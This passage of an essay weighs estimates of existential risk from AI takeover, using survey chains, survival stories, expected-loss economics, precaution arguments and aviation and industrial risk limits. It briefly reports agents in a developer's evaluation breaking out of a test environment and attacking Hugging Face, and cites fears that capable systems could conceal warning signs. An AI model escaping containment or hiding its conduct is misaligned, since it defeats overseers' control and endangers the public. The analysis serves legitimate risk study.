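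| Step | Survey average | About a third lower |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 66% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks good enough to use | 72.8% | 50% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 43% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 58% |
| The damage grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 39% |
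| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 59% |
| **All six** | **18.7%** | **1.9%** |

No single change in the table is dramatic. Someone who gives a step a 58% chance and someone who gives it an 85% chance would both call it likely, but over six steps such differences reduce the total tenfold. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginal experts gave somewhat higher answers, and their total came to 29.6%. Bates suspects a selection effect, with people who find AI very worrying being more likely to become experts on it.

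A chain like this can make a catastrophe look less likely than it is. Each extra step lowers the total unless the estimator is certain of it, and six steps at 90% each multiply to 53%. Estimators may also forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems have already caused enormous damage despite people's efforts, people are probably bad at controlling them, so the estimated chance that the damage continues should be higher.

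This chain also leaves out much of what Davidson and colleagues fear. The third step removes every case in which someone deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task, which at these figures is about 27% of all futures with AGI. Those futures may be terrible, but the 18.7% covers only AI that is out of control.

### Asking what would have to go right

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other side. Instead of asking how AI could destroy humanity, the three philosophers list four ways in which humanity might survive:

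- Scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Some powerful AI does have destructive goals, but people reliably detect it and disable it.

Any one of these is enough. Cappelen and colleagues compare the situation to four tosses of weighted coins. If the first lands heads, humanity survives, and if it lands tails, humanity must toss the next. Destruction requires four tails. So if each way of surviving has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is

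0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

An optimist who gives each of the four ways of surviving a 90% chance gets a probability of destruction of 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or one in ten thousand. A pessimist who gives each one a 10% chance gets 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%. A ninefold difference in the chance given to each way of surviving becomes a 6,561-fold difference in the estimated probability of destruction.

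The probabilities multiply as they did in Carlsmith's chain, but the burden of proof shifts to those who expect survival. Someone who doubts a story of destruction can attack only its weakest step, whereas someone who expects survival has to say which of the four will save us and how sure they are of it. Each has a known difficulty. Companies are spending heavily to overcome any scientific barriers. A ban needs the whole world to agree while every country is tempted to cheat. Powerful AI systems might compete with people for resources, and the more powerful they are, the more reliable the oversight has to be. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that someone who is 80% confident that a barrier or a ban will save us must still be at least 75% confident in good goals or oversight to keep the total risk at 5% or less. They think the 90% optimist is overconfident and that the risk is probably at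 least 5%.

The list may be incomplete, as Cappelen and colleagues recognise, and each further way to survive would reduce the total. Their figure also differs in scope from the surveys'. It covers a few thousand years, which allows far more time for disaster than a forecast for 2100 does. However, it leaves out a future in which AI governs humanity but lets people run their private lives. That future would be a takeover if people had not agreed to it, so a takeover could be more likely than destruction.

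### Uncertainty about each step

These calculations use one number per step, as if each were known exactly. Bates argues that uncertainty about those numbers matters as much as the numbers themselves. Using the full spread of the respondents' answers, he gets a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, far below the 18.7% he gets by multiplying the averages. He concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

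Suppose, for example, that a catastrophe needs four steps, and each has either a 90% or a 10% chance of happening, but nobody knows which. The average for each step is 50%, so the average risk is 6.25%. But there are 16 equally likely combinations, and in 11 of them at least two steps have a 10% chance, which puts the risk below 1%. In one combination, all four steps have a 90% chance and the risk is 66%. That case supplies about two-thirds of the average. So a person could truthfully say both that the risk is probably below 1% and that it averages 6.25%.

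A regulator calculating an expected loss needs the average risk, because the rare high-risk cases account for most of the expected harm. Bates is right that the average describes hardly any of the possible worlds, and he wants funders to spend more on finding out whether ours is a dangerous one. Until they find out, the regulator has to allow for all of those worlds.

The example also assumes that the four doubts are unrelated. If they are related, so that the four steps are either all very likely or all very unlikely, the average risk rises from 6.25% to about 33%. The doubts might well be related, since whatever makes an AI system hard to align could also make it hard to detect and stop. Bates acknowledges that his result holds only for certain structures of the problem. He doesn't call even 1.6% negligible, and says he would think very hard before donating bone marrow if the procedure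 had that chance of killing him.

### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the use of these estimates in policy in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024). They argue that a government should act on a probability only if there are good grounds for it, and they examine three possible grounds.

The most familiar basis for estimating a probability is past frequency. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident because thousands of similar drivers have had accidents or avoided them. Such a group of similar cases is called a reference class, and AI takeover doesn't have one. An estimator could compare AI to earlier inventions, none of which ended humanity, or to the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for other species. These comparisons give very different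 estimates, and there is no data for choosing between them.

A tested theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate the chance of it because they understand orbits and can count asteroids and craters. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI systems develop goals or how societies lose control of them. Carlsmith's premises organise the problem, but people still have to guess the probabilities.

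That leaves the judgement of skilled forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a forecaster's record on ordinary events is a poor guide to their accuracy on very rare ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred unrelated disasters when the true chance of each is 0.1%. Probably none will happen, and the forecaster will look well calibrated, because even if the 1% forecasts were all correct, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no disasters. It would take about 300 such forecasts without a disaster to cast serious doubt on the 1%. Forecasts of human extinction have the further problem that nobody could score them if it happened.

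Others object to the lack of detail. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts one popular scenario, in which AI designs a virus that kills everyone. He compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. If designing a virus were easy, he says, designing drugs would be easy too.

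Xing's objection applies to extinction by plague, but not to gradual disempowerment or a coup, which would need no virus. Khlaaf's objection can be partly answered by testing individual steps in the chain that leads to a takeover. Nobody can safely test whether AI would take over the world, but researchers can test whether a system hides what it is doing or breaks out of a test environment. The attack on Hugging Face showed that one group of agents did break out. Such evidence makes some steps less speculative, but it doesn't give a probability for the whole chain.

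Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer, and I think it succeeds against anyone who treats 10% as a measurement. It doesn't show that the risk is zero, and they don't claim it does. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, accepts their premise but draws the opposite lesson. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says that nobody knows how to estimate the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but that 10% seems "not an unreasonable estimate" and people should obviously be cautious. Caution can make sense without a reliable probability, as it does when someone declines to eat a mushroom she can't identify.

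But the walker loses only a snack, while a society that gave up advanced AI might lose a great deal. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities to costly restrictions that make sense only if the probability is high. They could add that people can imagine almost any invention ending in disaster, and that no inventor can disprove every such story. A demand for heavy assurance therefore needs some positive reason to take the danger seriously. Two reasons are the behaviour of AI agents in 2026 and Bengio's point that nobody can yet demonstrate control of such systems.

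Unreliability affects low estimates as much as high ones. If the experts' 3% is only a guess, so are the superforecasters' 0.38% and LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%. A government that requires nothing of developers is implicitly relying on one of the low guesses. An aircraft manufacturer with no data on how often a part failed could not use that lack of data as evidence that the part was safe.

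### What this means for the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby demand assurance against even unlikely threats, but most published estimates are not low by engineering standards. The superforecasters' median for extinction, one of the lowest from any group, is about one in 260 by 2100, or roughly one in 20,000 a year if spread evenly. Even one in 260 is higher than the one-in-a-thousand chance of a crash that would ground an airline. The expert panel put the chance of a mass-casualty catastrophe under slow progress at 2%, and the AI researchers' median is 10%.

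None of these figures proves that the danger is large, but a sceptic who rejects them all as guesses has no basis left for saying that it is small. So when people who demand heavy assurance assume a low probability, they are making a concession to sceptics, in order to argue that heavy assurance would be justified even if the true risk were far below what most surveys report.

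## Why should an unlikely catastrophe call for heavy assurance?

Three arguments could justify heavy assurance even if an AI takeover is very unlikely: the expected loss is still large, a missed warning does far more harm than a false alarm, and nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe and try again. The arguments rest on different premises and don't all support the same policy.

### Expected loss

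About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If AI had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing them all, the expected loss would be 820,000 lives a year, twenty times the number who die on American roads. At one in a million it would be 8,200 lives, and at one in a billion, about eight. These figures exclude people not yet born. A "low probability" of catastrophe could therefore mean an expected death toll as high as that of a major cause of death or well below that of lightning.

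Governments already put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a safety measure such as a crash barrier is worth building. They base it on what people will pay to be a little safer, or on how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* At that value, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 is an expected loss of $389 billion a year for 330 million Americans. A risk of one in a million comes to $3.9 billion, and one in a billion to $3.9 million. No agency has an official price for losing self-government,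 so this method undercounts the harm of a takeover that leaves people alive.

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even at $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, the highest official rate they cite. This leaves $646 billion, still well above the cost, and about 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

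The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least a tenth of a percentage point. Shulman and Thornley defend this by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems modest, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. Nearly all of the money would go to protection against pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance.

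In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. He begins with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up roughly 4% of a year's GDP to limit it, although he grants that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

In his model, a typical person divides an income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. At the end of a period, AI either kills everyone or does not. The person chooses x to maximise

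u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the wellbeing that consumption brings, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of the rest of life, and β discounts V because it lies in the future. Spending more on safety means consuming less now but having a better chance of living to enjoy V. The person should keep spending on safety until another dollar spent on it is worth no more than another dollar of consumption.

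Jones assumes a one-time extinction risk of 1% over ten years, half of which money could remove. Spending an entire year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times a year's consumption, and future generations count for nothing. With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

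| Change to the inputs | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The best share averaged 8.1%, but in a third of the runs it was zero.

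These shares look too high because Jones, in the draft dated March 2025, appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk but only one year when calculating the cost. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs nearly 1.6 years' GDP. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP at Jones's valuation. If the cost also covered all ten years, the baseline inputs would justify no spending, because even the first dollar would buy only about 42 cents' worth of safety. In the abstract of the chapter published later, Jones still puts the justified amount at 1% of GDP a year or more in most scenarios.

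That does not mean safety work is a bad buy. Jones's baseline makes the very pessimistic assumption that spending a year of American output, some $28 trillion, would remove only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that $400 billion would remove twice as much, though mostly from dangers other than AI. Whether society should spend heavily therefore depends at least as much on how well the spending works as on how terrible the catastrophe would be.

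Other large estimates are upper limits on what society should spend. If a life is valued at $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, and Jones spreads this over twenty years to get about 5% of GDP a year. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that even at a risk of about 1%, society should give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. But they assume that the payment guarantees a good outcome, which no safety programme can do.

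Expected loss therefore only partly supports Bloomfield and Rushby's case. It justifies heavy spending against a risk of several per cent if the spending works, but the justification weakens at very low probabilities. Even with the draft's generous arithmetic, the best amount to spend in Jones's model drops to zero when the initial risk is 0.1% and the other inputs stay the same.

### Unequal errors

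Price's argument doesn't depend on an exact probability. Anyone who receives a warning can make two mistakes: acting on a false alarm or ignoring a real one. If the false alarm costs C and the ignored disaster costs L, acting is worthwhile once the probability of disaster exceeds roughly C/L. Suppose an unnecessary night in hospital costs $2,000 and a missed heart attack costs $2 million. A doctor should admit anyone with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of a heart attack, even though most of those patients will turn out to be fine. Price takes the hospital example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts it with criminal courts. Courts would rather free some guilty people than convict an innocent one, so the prosecution bears the heavier burden of proof.

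Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, to fail. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted such a disaster six months earlier. The day before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. After one NASA official said he was appalled and another asked whether they wanted him to wait until April, the managers overruled their engineers.

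Before NASA lost Challenger on the shuttle programme's 25th flight, it had in effect expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle would fail, when it should have required proof that the shuttle was safe. Its managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that the engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

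Price concludes that people who dismiss existential risk from AI bear a heavier burden of proof than people who warn of it. He criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". He argues that the journal needed enough expertise to be almost certain that Stuart Russell and other leading researchers were wrong before giving that advice, and that it could not have had such expertise. Credible experts who warn of a danger need to show only that it is real enough to investigate.

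Price admits the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team had designed the part that failed, but nobody has designed an AGI that takes over the world. NASA also had people whose job was to hear such warnings, even if they handled this one badly.

The low bar also depends on how much is lost by taking the precaution, C. NASA would have lost very little by waiting for warmer weather. C is also small if the response to a warning about AI is a research programme or an independent investigation, so a slight probability of catastrophe is enough to justify either. Withholding a technology that might cure diseases has a much larger C and needs a much higher probability to justify it. Price's argument is strongest as a case against ignoring the danger, and it weakens as the proposed precautions require greater sacrifices.

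### No second attempt

After the Challenger disaster, NASA redesigned the booster joints, and shuttles flew again in 1988. Much of aviation's safety comes from the same practice of investigating accidents and fixing what caused them. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to do this, so engineers would have to find the fault beforehand.

This can make waiting worthwhile even when launching immediately passes an expected-loss test. Imagine an AI system that would bring benefits worth 100 if it is safe and do damage worth 10,000 if it isn't, with a 0.5% chance that it isn't. Launching it now is worth

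0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000 = 49.5.

Now suppose that a year of testing would show for certain whether the system is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefits by 10. The developer would launch only a safe system, so waiting is worth 0.995 × 90, or about 89.6. If the tests showed nothing and the developer launched anyway, the delay would achieve nothing, and the value of waiting would fall to about 39.6.

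The argument therefore needs both the premise that the harm is permanent and the premise that the delay will teach people something or make the system safer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a similar principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argues that when a harm cannot be undone and regulators know little about it, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open.

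People can also learn from failures that stop short of catastrophe. Developers learned something about containing agents from the attack on Hugging Face. Such lessons make the irreversibility argument weak if the final failure would resemble earlier ones, but the argument is still strong if more capable systems learn to conceal the warning signs, as Carlsmith fears.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

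If any harm is worth preventing once it is large enough, someone can always demand action by describing a larger one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger offers more. However unlikely Pascal thinks repayment is, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look profitable. Philosophers call a view fanatical if it always prefers a large enough prize, however improbable, to a modest benefit that is certain.

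Arguments about existential risk can become fanatical when they count everyone who might ever live. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that lowering existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the same reduction saves 82 lives on average. Häggström, who takes AI risk very seriously, wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking such reasoning literally.

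Shulman and Thornley share the worry. They argue that, in principle, a government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sustaining underground colonies, and voters would vote it out. Their own calculation avoids the problem by relying on what present people will pay for their own safety. A mugger cannot exploit it, because the number of present people he could threaten is limited.

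A simpler defence is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed treating anything below 1 in 10,000 as zero, since a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next day. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends the same policy with a far lower threshold. But whether a risk falls below any such threshold depends on how one divides it up. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from AI, about 1 in 260 by 2100, is well above Buffon's threshold. Expressed as 1 in 20,000 a year, the same estimate falls below it, so a government that reviewed the risk annually could ignore it every time.

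Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) accepts the uncomfortable conclusion that a tiny chance of an immense benefit can be better than the certainty of saving one life. Most people would give up that certainty for a 99.9% chance of saving a million. They would presumably then accept a slightly smaller chance of saving vastly more, and so on. After enough steps, they have a one-in-a-trillion chance of something immense. Anyone who stops along the way has to say that, at some step, a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in the benefit.

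We can decide about AI without settling this dispute. Wilkinson's sequence requires benefits that can grow without limit, but the benefit of saving everyone alive today is limited. Published estimates of the risk from AI are also far higher than one in a trillion. The objection does rule out reading Bloomfield and Rushby as saying that existential threats demand massive assurance at any probability above zero.

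David Thorstad, another philosopher, argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that even people who care about the distant future often overestimate the value of reducing existential risk now, because humanity has to survive later dangers too. If the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one is worth five centuries of human life on average. Halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving it, a gain of half a century. If the risk is only 2% in every century, survival is worth fifty centuries, but halving this century's risk adds only one percentage point, so the gain is again half a century. As long as the risk is the same in every century, eliminating all of this century's danger is worth at most one century of human life.

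Reducing existential risk has astronomical value only if the risk is high now but will soon fall to almost zero and stay there for a very long time. Some people expect a safe superintelligence to make the risk that low and keep it there, but they also need to argue for that. Thorstad's calculation weakens arguments based on trillions of future people. It doesn't change the estimates for the present population, and one century of human life is still a great deal to lose.

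### The cost of delay

Precaution can also harm people. Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a principle against any step that might do serious harm would forbid regulating a technology as well as using it, because regulation might also do serious harm. For example, it would forbid both introducing a new drug, because of its side effects, and withholding it, because patients would die without it.

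Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes this case for AI. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, the condition being ordinary human mortality, which kills 170,000 people a day. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and gives them 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately, with probability x. Launching raises life expectancy when

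(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when the risk is below about 97%. If a good outcome added only 20 years, the limit would fall to about 33%.

Judging the gamble by life expectancy alone is fanaticism in the other direction. Life expectancy rises from 40 years to 70 even with a 95% chance that everybody dies at once. Few people would take that gamble, and Bostrom notes that most would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and immediate death. His later models allow for such caution. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He also objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about.

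Bostrom's more detailed models support a much less reckless approach. They assume that safety work makes some progress each year and moves fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many cases the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it. He adds that his analysis does not by itself imply any policy, since a badly designed pause could, for instance, drive development to less careful countries or into military programmes.

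At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or roughly three-quarters of 1% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, provided it lowered the risk of extinction by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. If the total risk were smaller than that, a year's delay could not save more lives than it lost.

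Delaying superintelligence also affects dangers unrelated to AI. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence might protect people from engineered pandemics and other threats, so postponing it leaves them exposed for longer. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk when AI is a large part of it and raise the total when AI is a small part.

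These drawbacks are a reason to avoid long or pointless delays, but they also show why assurance is worth having. The whole benefit of the year's testing in the example came from learning whether the system was safe.

### Resilience instead of prevention

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of extinction probabilities in policy and propose an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity and the internet did, because organisations are slow to change how they work. This would give people time to notice problems and respond. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock, through measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They would rather stop phishing with email filters and secure browsers than rely on models refusing to write the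 emails. They also oppose limiting advanced AI to a few approved companies, because this would concentrate power and leave society dependent on those companies' safeguards.

The great advantage of resilience over expensive prevention is that it helps whether or not the takeover theorists are right. But it can help against an existential catastrophe only by stopping a smaller failure from growing into one. For example, good cyber defences could keep an escaped AI system from spreading.

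Slow adoption also protects people only from systems that have to be adopted before they can do harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a developer's evaluation, so the attack didn't depend on any customer adopting them. And a technology can be normal and still need strict proof of safety. Air travel has been normal for generations, but regulators still require manufacturers to show that a new airliner is safe before it carries passengers.

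### Spending on safety and forbidding deployment

Most of the arithmetic above concerns how much society should spend to lower the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's demand can also be read more strictly, as a ban on deploying a dangerous system until its developer has shown that it is safe. A government could accept the case for spending without accepting the ban.

A safety programme costs far less than a ban on a valuable AI system, so a smaller reduction in risk can justify it. If each life is valued at $11.8 million and only American lives are counted, a US safety programme costing $10 billion a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of extinction by about 1 in 390,000. Banning a system that would have raised national output by 5% costs about $1.4 trillion a year, so the ban has to lower the yearly risk by about 1 in 2,800. Both policies could be worthwhile if the danger is as great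 as many researchers believe, but neither is if the total risk is only one in a million a year.

Prohibiting low-probability risks therefore requires a premise beyond expected loss. The most plausible one is that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on other people without their consent. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and his two closest relatives. The driver asks first and the passenger refuses, but AI companies have not asked the people their systems might kill.

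The same point undermines Bostrom's comparison with surgery. A surgeon who operates on a patient against his will wrongs him, even if the operation would raise his life expectancy, because the patient has the right to decide whether the odds are good enough. Häggström thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a complete ban, so he suggests requiring consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

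In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker replies that people endanger one another all the time. A driver might hit a pedestrian, and someone who stops for a chat might pass on the flu. If imposing any risk on others were wrong, nobody could leave the house, so everyone still has to argue about the size of the risk.

Decker is right that consent can't mean asking every individual about every danger. But society, not the driver, decides how much danger a driver may impose on others. Drivers need a licence and a roadworthy car, and most of the people they put at risk also benefit from the roads. For larger dangers, such as nuclear power stations, public authorities decide on everyone's behalf and require evidence first. This form of consent is weaker than Häggström wants, but it is workable, and it gives a reason for the prohibition that does not depend on multiplying probabilities by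 billions of lives.

Developers should have to prove that the risk from their systems is acceptably small, because they choose to create that risk, know most about the systems, and receive a large share of the profit while other people bear most of the possible harm. If the public had to prove the danger, a company could improve its legal position by not investigating. Requiring proof from developers is fair only if they can know in advance what would count as enough, so the authorities have to say how small a risk they will accept.

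## How small would the risk have to be?

Regulators have set numerical limits on deadly accidents in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry for decades. AI has no agreed limit, so people who propose one mostly borrow from these industries.

### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by how much harm they do and gives each class its own limit:

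| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major, such as distress or possible injury to passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, with several deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

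A catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the entire operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby show how this requirement leads to a numerical limit. All the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, which last about 90 minutes on average. A billion flights take 1.5 billion hours, so the failure must happen less than about once in a billion hours.

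The International Federation of Airworthiness gets the same number by starting from the whole aircraft. The aim is that faulty systems cause fewer than one accident in 10 million flight hours. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident on a large aircraft, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one accident in a billion flight hours. The one-in-a-billion figure therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. An AI developer who borrowed it would have to count the ways a system could cause a catastrophe, because a hundred of them at one in a billion each add up to one in 10 million.

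The FAA requires more than a low estimated probability of catastrophe. Designers must assume that any single part will fail, however reliable it is, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe. The FAA also generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient, because the calculation is itself uncertain. A similar rule for AI would forbid any design that relied on a single guardrail to prevent a disaster.

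### Nuclear and industrial safety

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It rules out risks in the top band whatever their benefits, except in unusual circumstances, and treats risks in the bottom band as broadly acceptable. People may tolerate risks in the middle band for the sake of benefits such as electricity or jobs, provided the operator keeps those risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

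Under ALARP, an operator has to keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. A plant owner who could prevent one death, on average, with a £200,000 sprinkler system would have to install it, but could probably refuse a £50 million system that did no better.

HSE draws the lines between the bands using a person's chance of being killed in a year. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below one in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable for both.

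These limits for individuals don't work for extinction risk. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone, each person's annual risk would also be one in a million. That is at the edge of the broadly acceptable band, even though everyone would die together. Regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once.

HSE considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the accident is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This limit comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived near large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk remaining after improvements was barely tolerable.

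### Extending the curve to eight billion deaths

Engineers plot such limits on an FN-curve, which shows how frequent (F) accidents that kill at least N people may be. The curve slopes downwards because deadlier accidents have to be rarer. HSE's limit for 50 deaths supplies one point on the curve. The simplest way to draw the rest is to require that an accident ten times as deadly be ten times as rare, which gives

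F = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N per year.

The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an event that kills 1,000 people, and 1 in 800 billion a year for one that kills eight billion. At the second rate, such an event would happen on average once in nearly sixty times the age of the universe.

There are good reasons not to rely on this result. A regulator who especially dreads large accidents could require that an accident ten times as deadly be a hundred times as rare. The limit for eight billion deaths would then be about 1 in 128 billion billion a year, or 160 million times stricter, even though both curves start at the same point.

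Regulators also disagree about the starting point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of the limits that industries and countries apply to accidents with 1,000 deaths. The limits range from one in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland.

HSE warns that its limit applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying it to human extinction is even harder to justify. An FN-curve also counts only deaths, so it would put no limit on a takeover in which nobody died.

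HSE acknowledges that society may reject some hazards because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Taken literally, that would rule out any activity with the slightest chance of ending the world, which is the fanaticism that Pascal's mugger exploits. The extended curve is still useful as a rough comparison, because it shows that ordinary industrial reasoning, applied to everyone alive, leads to a limit far below one in a billion a year.

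### The bomb and the atmosphere

Physicists faced a question like this in 1942, when Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released enough heat to ignite the surrounding air, the reaction might spread around the Earth. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), a year after the first bombs exploded. A fire goes out if it loses heat faster than it produces it. The three physicists calculated that burning air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could replace it, even on assumptions that favoured ignition. They still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and lacked good experimental support.

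The story's best-known number comes from the novelist Pearl Buck. In a 1959 magazine article, she reported a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the Chicago part of the bomb project. By her account, Compton would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

There are reasons to doubt this. Buck was writing 17 years after Teller raised the question. The 1946 report compares energy gains with energy losses but gives no probability of disaster. Bethe denied in 1976 that such a probability had ever existed, saying that ignition was impossible. Compton may have meant the figure only to illustrate how sure he wanted to be.

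If Buck's account is accurate, Compton did well to decide how much risk was too much before he had an estimate. But an estimate just below the limit deserves suspicion. Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and the physicists had a similar incentive because they wanted their project to continue.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the Compton constant, his name for the probability that people lose control of a superintelligence. His own estimate was about 90%. He told the *Guardian* that feeling good about their systems isn't enough and that companies have to work out the percentage.

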